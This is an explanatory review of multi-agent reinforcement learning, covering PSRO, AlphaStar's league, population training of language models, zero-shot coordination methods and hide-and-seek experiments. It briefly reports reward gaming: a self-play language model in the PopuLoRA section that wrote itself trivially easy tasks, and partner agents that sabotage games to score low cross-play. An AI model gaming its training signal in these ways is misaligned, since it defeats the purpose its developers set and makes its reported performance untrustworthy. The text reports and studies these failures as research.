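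Computing the payoff table and the best responses both take a lot of processing. With ten policies per player, the table has 100 cells for two players and 100,000 for five. Each cell needs many games because results vary by chance. After 100 games between equal opponents, the measured win rate has a standard error of five percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes 2,500 games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the main computational bottleneck.

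Each best response takes a new run of deep reinforcement learning. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) proposed two ways to reduce this training. In one, Mixed-Oracles, the learner trains only against the opponent's newest policy and reuses what earlier runs learned about the older ones. Both needed substantially less simulation and found solutions that were at least as good.

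In a large game, step 4 finds only an approximate best response, so PSRO may stop even though a better response exists. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) also points out that the guarantees for equilibrium-based PSRO do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games.

### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used a population both to supply opponents and to evolve the learners' settings. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to capture each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can "tag" opponents to interrupt them. Each agent sees only the pixels of its own view and its game points, and every game uses a randomly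 generated map.

The researchers trained 30 agents at once. For each training game, the program drew teammates and opponents from this population, favouring agents of similar skill so that the result was uncertain. It measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess that estimates each player's strength from past results.

A single win or loss is very little feedback on thousands of actions. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for events that earn game points, such as capturing a flag. In the inner loop of training, agent $p$ used reinforcement learning to maximise

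$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_t)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ stands for the points it received at time $t$, and $w_p$ is its own rule for turning points into rewards. The outer loop changed $w_p$, along with settings such as the learning rate, to maximise the probability that the agent's team would win. It did this by replacing agents that performed badly with mutated copies of better ones.

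Suppose one agent's rule gives a large reward for tagging and almost none for capturing flags. The inner loop will make it good at tagging, but its team will lose, and the outer loop will eventually replace it with a copy of an agent whose rewards lead to more wins. People chose which events could earn points, and evolution set how much each was worth. A baseline agent with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving before it reached the level of strong human players, and one rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

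Jaderberg and colleagues then held a tournament with people experienced in first-person games, on maps new to both the people and the agents. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat a team of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time.

In a separate test, two professional games testers played against a fixed pair of agents and could talk to each other. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%. This test measures exploitability better than the tournament does, because the testers had time to look for weaknesses.

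The agents also reacted faster and tagged more accurately than people. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and succeeded in 80% of their tagging attempts, compared with 48%. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to a human level without retraining them, they won less often, but still more often than people did. People, however, saw a sharper picture and made 17% of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

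### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Many strategies counter one another, and players see only the parts of the map near their units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaStar learned this game in a league, a population whose members have different training roles.

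All the agents started as copies of networks trained to imitate people on 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then penalised them when their action probabilities differed from those of the imitating network. Random exploration is very unlikely to discover, for example, how to build flying units and use them well, because that takes thousands of suitable actions and a clumsy first attempt loses games. In a smaller experiment, agents trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1540 for agents trained with it.

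Twelve agents trained at the same time. For each race there was one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

- The main agents are the ones that the researchers wanted to use in the end. They played 35% of their games against one another's latest versions and 50% against all past players in the league. The remaining 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters, or more self-play if there were none.
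- The main exploiters trained only against main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- The league exploiters trained against all past players, to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The program regularly added frozen copies of all these agents to the league as new players. It added a copy of an exploiter once the exploiter had won more than 70% of its games against its targets or reached a time limit. The program then reset a main exploiter to the imitating network, and did the same to a league exploiter with a probability of 25%. These resets helped the exploiters find a variety of attacks. Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, since their purpose was to give the main agents something to learn from.

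The usual form of PSRO draws opponents from an equilibrium mixture. AlphaStar's league instead chooses past opponents by how often the learner beats them. If agent $A$ is choosing among a set of past players $\mathcal{C}$, it meets player $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p.$$

An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of 0, and a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues call this prioritised fictitious self-play. For main exploiters and struggling main agents they used $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. With three possible opponents, the probabilities would be:

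| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal weights | $1-x$ | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

This weighting matters because almost 900 players joined the league during training. If an agent chose among 900 opponents with equal probability, one opponent that always beat it would lower its average win rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so training would do little to teach it a defence.

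The league trained for 44 days. The researchers then entered the three main agents anonymously in StarCraft II's official online matchmaking system, with limits on how quickly the agents could act. The final agents reached grandmaster level with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with 84% for the imitating networks. The final ratings came from 30 games per race against opponents who did not know they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the ratings therefore do not directly measure how well people could exploit it in repeated play.

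Smaller experiments, with one map and only Protoss players, tested what the different roles contributed:

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance measures how well one league does against another when each mixes its players in equilibrium proportions. Exploiters improved both measures, especially relative population performance.

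The researchers also compared ways of choosing opponents, using main agents only. Self-play alone gave a rating of 1519, close to the 1540 for an equal mix of self-play and prioritised past opponents. However, the agents trained by self-play alone were more likely to forget how to beat their own past versions. Choosing evenly among all past players, as in fictitious play, gave only 1143, which suggests that training only against past players is slow.

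Few groups had the computing power to repeat the full experiment. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt that used five learners to copy AlphaStar's league. The system generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30.

### How many opponents a game requires

Self-play needs only one policy to keep improving in a fully transitive game, where anything that beats the current policy also beats every weaker policy, but it needs three in rock-paper-scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) asked how many it needs in games that people play for fun.

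They proposed that the strategies in such a game form a spinning top. Height stands for overall strength, and width for the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because few strategies are extremely bad or extremely good. The middle contains many styles of play, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

The middle can be very wide. Strategies could use their early moves to send each other an identification number, look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and play so that this happens. If both players can send $n$ bits of information while either result is still possible, the game contains $2^n$ strategies (rounded down) with any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all of them. Czarnecki and colleagues calculated that $n$ is 5.58 for tic-tac-toe, which allows a cycle of 47 strategies,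 and at least 1,000 for Go. Nobody would seriously play these strategies, but they show that a training method cannot feasibly work through every cycle.

The argument for populations is easiest to follow if the strategies form layers, in which every strategy beats everything in the layers below and cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose each new policy has to beat every member of the pool. If the pool contains a whole layer, the new policy must come from a higher layer, because a strategy from a lower layer would lose to the pool and one from the same layer would have to beat itself. If the pool contains only part of the layer, the new policy may be a sideways step, such as from rock to paper. A pool at least as large as the widest layer it has to pass through will therefore keep improving. The higher layers are narrower, so a smaller pool is enough there.

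Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that tree search, imitation of people and well-designed networks all let an agent start at a higher level of skill, where there are fewer cycles of strategies that beat one another. This could help explain why AlphaZero succeeded without training against past opponents.

The researchers tested the idea on eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, as well as on AlphaStar's league. For each board game, they made about 1,000 players from search programs of different strengths, some of which tried to lose, and recorded the results of play between them. All nine sets of results had the spinning-top shape.

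They then simulated learning with pools of different sizes. Each pool began with the weakest players, and at every step the weakest player that could beat the pool on average replaced its oldest member. Learning cycled with small pools, but pools above a critical size reached the best player in almost every game. In the Disc game, an artificial game made entirely of cycles, no pool size prevented cycling.

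*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of human chess games from two websites. At any level of strength, the group of strategies to cover was never much larger than 50, so a population of about 50 would be enough.

In AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. The league had more exploiters than main agents, but that cannot explain the difference. If a quarter of the players were main agents and cycles were equally common among all players, there would be about 63 cycles with an exploiter for each one without, rather than 15,000.

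However, a designer cannot use the theory to choose the size of a pool, because finding the width of the widest layer requires searching the entire game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game. Real strategies also do not form neat layers, although Czarnecki and colleagues proved a weaker version of the result that does not assume layers. The experiments covered only a tiny sample of strategies, since even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ of them. The simulated learners chose from a fixed list of players, whereas a real agent has to discover each new strategy through training.

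AlphaStar's league is an especially unusual sample of players because the later ones trained to beat the earlier ones, which could not adapt in return. The early players therefore look as if they were trying to lose, which helps produce the narrow bottom of the spinning top.

### Populations of language models

In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas to Absolute Zero. When a single model both wrote and solved its own programming tasks, it learned to write ones it could easily solve. By the 100th training step, some of its programs only multiplied a number by three.

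PopuLoRA replaces the single model with four teachers, which set the tasks, and four students, which solve them. To save memory, all eight share one 7-billion-parameter model whose weights stay fixed. Each adds only its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared model.

At each step, the program pairs every teacher with a student, favouring evenly matched pairs. The teacher receives a reward of $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of attempts in which the student solves the task, or 0 if the student never succeeds. Every ten steps, the program replaces the weakest teacher and the weakest student with mutated or combined copies of stronger ones. Here evolution changes the adapters' weights, while all adapters share the same training settings, such as the learning rate.

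The students' success rate rose and fell repeatedly as teachers found harder tasks and students caught up, and the teachers' programs became more complex. The researchers tested the trained models on three programming and seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score on all ten | Score on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | 42.3% | 16.5% |
| One teacher and one student | 44.9% and 45.4% | 16.6% and 17.3% |
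| Four teachers and four students | 44.9% and 45.5% | 27.1% and 27.4% |

On average, a single teacher and student did as well as the larger population, so most of the overall improvement came from separating the two roles. The larger population did clearly better on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive-programming problems, but was about one point behind the single pair on the other nine benchmarks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues write that the population beat the single model on every mathematics benchmark, but in their full table it scored lower on two, AIME 2024 and GSM8K.

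In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) used a population only to improve training. Eight copies of a model trained separately on the same tasks, such as solving logic puzzles or using simulated apps, and never played one another or set one another tasks. In the original 2017 method, a weak learner copies a stronger one's weights and settings, then typically multiplies a setting by 0.8 or 1.2. Xu and colleagues made their learners copy less readily, because scores on small validation sets are noisy and frequent copying makes the learners too similar.

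In their method, each learner compares its validation score with those of its peers after the same amount of computing time, and only the bottom quarter can change. A learner far behind the best one copies a strong learner's weights, randomly chooses between its own value and that learner's for each setting, and then mutates the settings. A learner that is moderately behind keeps its weights and mutates its settings. In the main experiments, each setting had a 20% chance of changing. Those that changed were usually multiplied or divided by between 1.1 and 1.5.

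Suppose six of the eight learners score 60%, one scores 58% and one scores 48%, so the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points. The threshold for copying is the larger of the standard deviation and 5% of the best score, or about 4 points. The threshold for mutating settings is the larger of a tenth of the standard deviation and 2% of the best score, or 1.2 points. The learner at 48% is 12 points behind the best, so it copies a stronger learner. The one at 58% is 2 points behind, so it only mutates its settings.

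Xu and colleagues compared this with eight independent training runs that used the same amount of computing. The table gives scores on held-out tests, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "selected learner" is the one with the highest validation score, which a developer would normally keep.

| Test | Average, independent | Average, population | Selected learner, independent | Selected learner, population |
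|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 75.4% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Enigmata, poor initial settings | 40.9% | 76.4% | 45.9% | 76.7% |
| Nemotron (mixed reasoning) | 49.3% | 60.6% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| AppWorld (using apps), normal | 77.0% | 84.7% | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8% | 63.2% | 68.4% | 64.2% |

The population had a higher average than the independent runs on every test, but a developer needs only one good model. When only the best models are compared, the method made almost no difference on Enigmata with good initial settings, and it did worse on AppWorld's harder test. It helped most with poor initial settings, because independent runs then deteriorated and never recovered.

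Copying and mutation both contributed to the improvement. With poor initial settings on Enigmata, copying without mutation gave an average of 70.1%, compared with 76.4% for the full method. On Nemotron, mutation without copying gave 52.2%, compared with 60.6%. The researchers also combined the population's final settings on Nemotron into one fixed set and used it for eight new independent runs. These did better than the original independent runs but worse than the population, so better fixed settings explain only part of the improvement.

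## Training agents to work with unfamiliar partners

An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against any opponent, but cooperation offers no comparable safety, because a good partner must fit its actions to the other player's. Agents trained by self-play cooperate well with the partners they trained with, but often badly with others.

### Training a team on one reward

One way to train a team is to treat it as a single agent that receives everyone's observations and chooses everyone's actions, but the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that this approach failed even with two players, because of what they call the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's random attempts mostly interfere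 with it and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing.

Alternatively, each agent can learn separately from the team's reward, but this runs into the credit assignment problem, especially when agents cannot see what their teammates are doing.

Sunehag and colleagues proposed splitting the team's value into one part for each of the $d$ agents:

$$Q(h^1,\dots,h^d,\,a^1,\dots,a^d) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} Q_i(h^i, a^i)$$

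Here $h^i$ is the history of what agent $i$ has observed and done, and $a^i$ is its next action. The training program compares the sum with the team's reward plus the estimated value of what comes next, and adjusts all the agents' networks to reduce the difference, so the agents don't need individual rewards.

After training, the agents can act separately. Suppose one agent's values are 2 for going left and 1 for going right, and the other's are 0 for waiting and 3 for moving. The combination with the highest total, 5, is going left and moving, and each agent finds its part by picking the action with its own highest value.

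The individual values mean little by themselves, because adding 1 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 1 from all of the other's leaves every total unchanged. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the individual values are, strictly speaking, utilities, because none of them estimates an expected return.

In two-player maze tasks where each agent saw only a few squares around it, splitting the value worked much better than either alternative, especially when the agents also shared weights. Agents that share weights use identical networks, and a label in the input can indicate each agent's role, as in OpenAI Five.

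Joint training of this kind amounts to cooperative self-play. Agents that share weights train with copies of themselves. Agents with separate weights still train only with one another, so they can come to rely on any habit they have learned together.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show why this is a problem. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward. Otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9.

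Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine levers worth 1.0 and earn the highest possible score. Which lever they settle on depends on chance events in training, so it is a convention, meaning an arbitrary choice that works only if the partner makes it too. Two agents from separate training runs choose the same lever one time in nine, which gives an average reward of 0.11. They would have earned 0.9 every time if both had chosen the only lever with a different reward.

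An algorithm that maximises the self-play score will never choose the 0.9 lever, so improving the algorithm's ability to maximise that score does not help. Hu and colleagues use the term "zero-shot coordination" for working with a new partner without a chance to agree on a strategy beforehand.

### Cross-play

Cross-play tests agents with partners from separate training runs. Researchers usually present the results as a matrix, in which each row is the agent in the first seat and each column is the agent in the second. Suppose three self-play runs of the lever game settle on levers 2, 5 and 5:

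| | Run A (lever 2) | Run B (lever 5) | Run C (lever 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run B** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Run C** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which are all perfect. The cross-play score is the average of the other six cells, here 0.33. The matrix shows that runs B and C have found the same convention, which can't be seen from the average alone.

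Hu and colleagues made such matrices for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and use a limited supply of hints to tell each other the colours and numbers of their cards. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, and ran 10,000 games with every pairing. The basic method, SAD, is a self-play algorithm designed for this kind of game.

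| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical and don't predict the differences in cross-play. In one pairing of SAD agents, the first agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

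### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues propose Other-Play, a method that makes arbitrary conventions useless during training. It requires a list of the game's symmetries, meaning ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, the nine levers with a reward of 1.0 can be shuffled in any way. In Hanabi, the researchers used the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours.

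Ordinary self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the expected return of the two players' policies. Other-Play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. In practice, the training program draws a relabelling for each agent at the start of every game, and each agent sees and acts through its own.

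An agent that always chooses one particular lever worth 1.0 now has a partner who is equally likely to choose any of the nine such levers, so it earns 0.11 on average. Relabelling never changes the lever worth 0.9, so both agents can reliably choose it and earn 0.9, and training settles on that choice. In Hanabi, relabelling may turn a hint about blue into a hint about red by the time it reaches the partner. A private code based on blue then stops working, but a hint that tells the partner which cards share a colour is still useful.

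Codes that depended on particular colours were only one cause of poor cross-play in Hanabi. Training agents to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard improved cross-play more than Other-Play did. Some agents trained with Other-Play used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are rearranged.

Other-Play can also leave several equally good solutions that are incompatible. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a lever game with two rounds, in which the players see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either rule works perfectly and stays the same however the levers are relabelled. But an agent that repeats will then always fail to match one that switches.

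Other-Play also needs someone to supply the symmetries, which are computationally hard to find, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead train a series of policies, or levels, each of which learns to respond to the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success in 2020, but it became competitive when Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps the idea behind Other-Play but learns the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

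### Arbitrary conventions in language models

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on a game in which the first player sees either a cat or a dog and the second has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points, whereas using the light earns zero on average if the second player guesses its meaning at random.

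In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 interpreted it as a dog. Each model's written reasoning presented its choice as the usual or natural one. Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code, so it did well with a copy of itself. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made it play worse. It removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from 75%, and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw.

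More capable models were not reliably better. The small model Qwen3-14B almost always removed the wall, unlike the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning did make Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often.

Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to the models' prompts, telling them to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. Like Other-Play, this requires developers to agree on a general principle but not on a strategy for each game. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall. Across nine small games, it reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made the models too cautious in games where they had time to establish a convention together, because they kept choosing the safe option.

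### Fictitious Co-Play

Another remedy is to train an agent with many partners that follow different conventions. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and receive the same reward for every soup they deliver. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Save three copies of each: one before training, one when it reaches half its final score, and one at the end.
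2. Freeze all 96 copies and train a new agent to earn the highest average score with them.

Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and the earlier copies have different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. If all the agents kept learning together, as in some of the populations used for competitive games, they would tend to adopt the same habits.

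The early copies were essential. The table gives the average number of soups delivered with three kinds of test partner. The "cloned human" is a network trained to imitate recordings of people playing.

| Test partner | All copies | Only fully trained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Also varying the partners' network designs did not improve performance further. The Fictitious Co-Play agent even did better with the cloned human than an agent that had trained with a similar clone.

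However, Fictitious Co-Play would not solve the lever game. Fully trained self-play partners all choose 1.0 levers, so the best response to them is also a 1.0 lever, and a new partner will probably not choose the same one. The method works in Overcooked because a game lasts long enough for the agent to see what its partner is doing and adjust.

### More varied partners and faster adaptation

Training partners with different random seeds does not guarantee that they learn different conventions. Some methods therefore reward each new partner for a high self-play score and penalise it for a high cross-play score, which is its score when paired with partners already in the pool. But an agent can also get a low cross-play score without learning a useful new convention, by sabotaging the game whenever its partner behaves unfamiliarly.

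In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) prevent this sabotage by starting some self-play practice from situations that arose with other partners. An agent that sabotages play from those situations lowers its own self-play score. In a simple test with moving particles, sabotage occurred in 59% of cross-play games with the basic method, 9% with an earlier remedy and 1% with theirs.

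For Overcooked, the researchers added a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next in the game. Agents can practise on its predictions, so they need fewer real games. The number of game steps required grows in proportion to the number of partners, whereas in the two older methods it grows faster. The resulting partners delivered an average of 12.36 dishes in self-play and only 0.42 in cross-play. But an agent trained with them delivered 5.80 dishes with unfamiliar simulated partners, only slightly more than the 5.66 and 5.11 delivered by agents trained with the older methods' partners.

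Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They built on a 2025 finding by Jha and colleagues that self-play in many different kitchens is enough to make an agent better at working with new people. In the new method, CECP, six self-play agents first learn in randomly generated kitchens. A new agent then trains with frozen copies of them from different stages of training, again in varied kitchens, while also learning to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating what its partner will do.

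In a simple task where two agents had to meet at the same goal, agents trained by self-play in varied environments scored only about half as much as CECP agents when both the partner and the goal locations were new. In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score on five standard kitchens it had not trained on, although most of the competing methods had. CECP's partners were not especially varied by the researchers' measure, which compares how differently agents act in the same situation. They scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's partners, while another method's partners scored 0.43.

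CooT (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) adapts to a partner over several games without changing its weights. The researchers trained 36 partners with different hidden preferences, such as avoiding picking up dishes, and a best response to each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the best response's next action from a record of five games. With a new partner, the record starts empty and fills up as the two play.

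CooT earned an average of 68.79 points with unfamiliar simulated partners across five kitchens, where each delivery is worth 20 points. HSP, the best competing method that did not update its weights during the test, earned 56.16, although it scored slightly higher than CooT in two of the kitchens. When the researchers replaced CooT's partner, it took between one and six games to recover. CooT performed worse when given records of more than five games, probably because the older games no longer reflected how the partner was playing.

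### Testing with people and with models of people

All these methods have also had some testing with people. So has IAD, from *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), which trains one part of an agent to choose among a few distinct skills and another part to carry them out.

| Method | Simulated test partners | People | Result with people |
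|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | Agents from other runs | 20 | 15.75 points in Hanabi; a self-play agent got 9.15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Self-play agents, untrained agents, cloned human | 114 | Better than three other methods |
| Loo and colleagues' method | Agents from three methods | 40 | Similar to two older methods |
| CECP | Agents from other runs, cloned humans | 73 | Better than five other methods |
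| CooT | Agents with hidden preferences | 36 | 63.5 points; the next best got 53.0 |
| IAD | Self-play agents, cloned human | 24 | Better than the one alternative tested |

Scores with simulated partners do not always predict scores with people. The self-play agent in the Hanabi test scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, but averaged 9.15 with people. Wang and colleagues tested four methods with people, all in the same kitchen. HSP had the highest average of the four with simulated partners in that kitchen, 41.1 points compared with CooT's 38.3, but came last with people. An agent that only imitated best responses did much worse than HSP with simulated partners but better with people.

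Cloned humans are closer to real people, but an agent's score with a clone can still be a poor guide to its score with people. Ahmad and colleagues tested IAD and an older method, HiPT, with both a clone and real people. IAD scored higher than HiPT in all five kitchens with both kinds of partner, so testing with the clone ranked the two agents correctly. The scores themselves differed widely, however. In one kitchen, IAD scored 124 points with the clone and 198 with people, while in another it scored 97 with the clone and 60 with people.

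A clone learns from a limited set of recordings, and may repeat a common action or get stuck in situations the recordings do not cover. Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen, which they split between one clone for training and another for testing. A clone's policy is also fixed, whereas a person can learn an agent's habits and compensate for them.

Some of the tests gave people little time to do this. In Strouse and colleagues' study, participants played one-minute games and kept changing partners, and in Zhang and colleagues' study they played a single game with each agent. But Ahmad and colleagues gave participants a session of about 20 minutes with each of the two agents. Wang and colleagues had participants play eight games in a row with each agent, though in just one kitchen. Half of the 36 participants chose CooT as their favourite partner.

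## What agents learn from other agents that single-agent training does not teach

Training with other agents that learn, or with a varied set of agents, changes the task an agent faces. The effect on its policy is hard to isolate, because an agent trained with others often also has a different reward or a richer environment than the agent trained alone. The most informative experiments change the other agents and little else.

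### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with randomly placed walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each time step, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. During the first 40% of a game, the seekers cannot move and neither team receives a reward. The only other reward signal is a penalty for leaving the area, so agents are not rewarded directly for touching a box or a ramp.

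All agents shared one network and trained by self-play. New strategies appeared in this order:

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Seekers chase, hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Move a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the area before building |
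| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

Surfing works because agents can move themselves even when they are not touching the ground, so an agent that holds on to the box it is standing on moves the box too. The researchers had not foreseen surfing and had expected the game to end with the locked ramps.

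Each strategy became useful only because of the one before it. A ramp is no help to a seeker until the hiders have built a shelter, and the hiders have no reason to lock the ramps away until seekers use them. The reward alone would not have revealed this sequence. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

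The sequence also depended on the training setup. Fewer strategies appeared when the games varied less. When each update used 16,000 or 8,000 chunks of experience instead of 64,000, the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps. Baker and colleagues think this game is unlikely to produce more than the six stages.

The researchers compared these agents with others driven by curiosity, a common way to make an agent explore without giving it a specific task. In the simplest version, the program counts how often the agent has been in each situation and gives a higher reward for rare ones. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, a lone agent moved around a lot and pushed the boxes about. When it also covered details such as the boxes' rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less. A more advanced curiosity method did only slightly better when the agents were rewarded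 for novelty in everything they observed.

Curiosity therefore worked well only when people had chosen which details mattered, which hide-and-seek did not require. But the two setups differed in their rewards as well as in the presence of other agents, and some of the curious agents also shared their environment with others. The comparison shows that competition produced more purposeful behaviour than a reward for novelty, but a lone agent with some other reward might have learned to use the same tools.

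Baker and colleagues also tested whether the skills transferred to other tasks. They retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of object, and compared them with curiosity-trained agents and networks trained from scratch.

| New task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
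| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Build a shelter around an object | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

The last result is surprising because the hiders had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues conjecture that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the world, but that their skills were too closely tied to the original game to carry over. Agents tested later in hide-and-seek training did better on the navigation tasks, which require memory, but performance on the building tasks showed no such trend.

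### Learning what a partner is good at

A cleaner comparison keeps the game and the reward the same and varies the partners. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) did this in Overcooked, in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They split the work into two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each partner had a fixed policy and had to wait a set number of time steps between actions. During training, this wait was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, chosen separately for each subtask, so a partner could be quick with ingredients but slow at serving.

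The learning agent could not see these numbers. Its recurrent network carried a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next, so the agent could use information from earlier steps. It also had an extra action that set its partner's subtask. Apart from some early rewards for useful steps such as filling the pot, it was trained only to deliver soup, and neither its design nor its reward explicitly required it to represent its partner.

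The researchers compared this agent with three others, each of which lacked one feature:

| Agent | Memory | Varied partners in training | Control over the partner's subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single partner | Yes | No | Yes |
| No influence | Yes | Yes | No |

With new partners in five kitchens, the full version of the agent delivered more soup than the version without memory and the one trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the subtask they were faster at.

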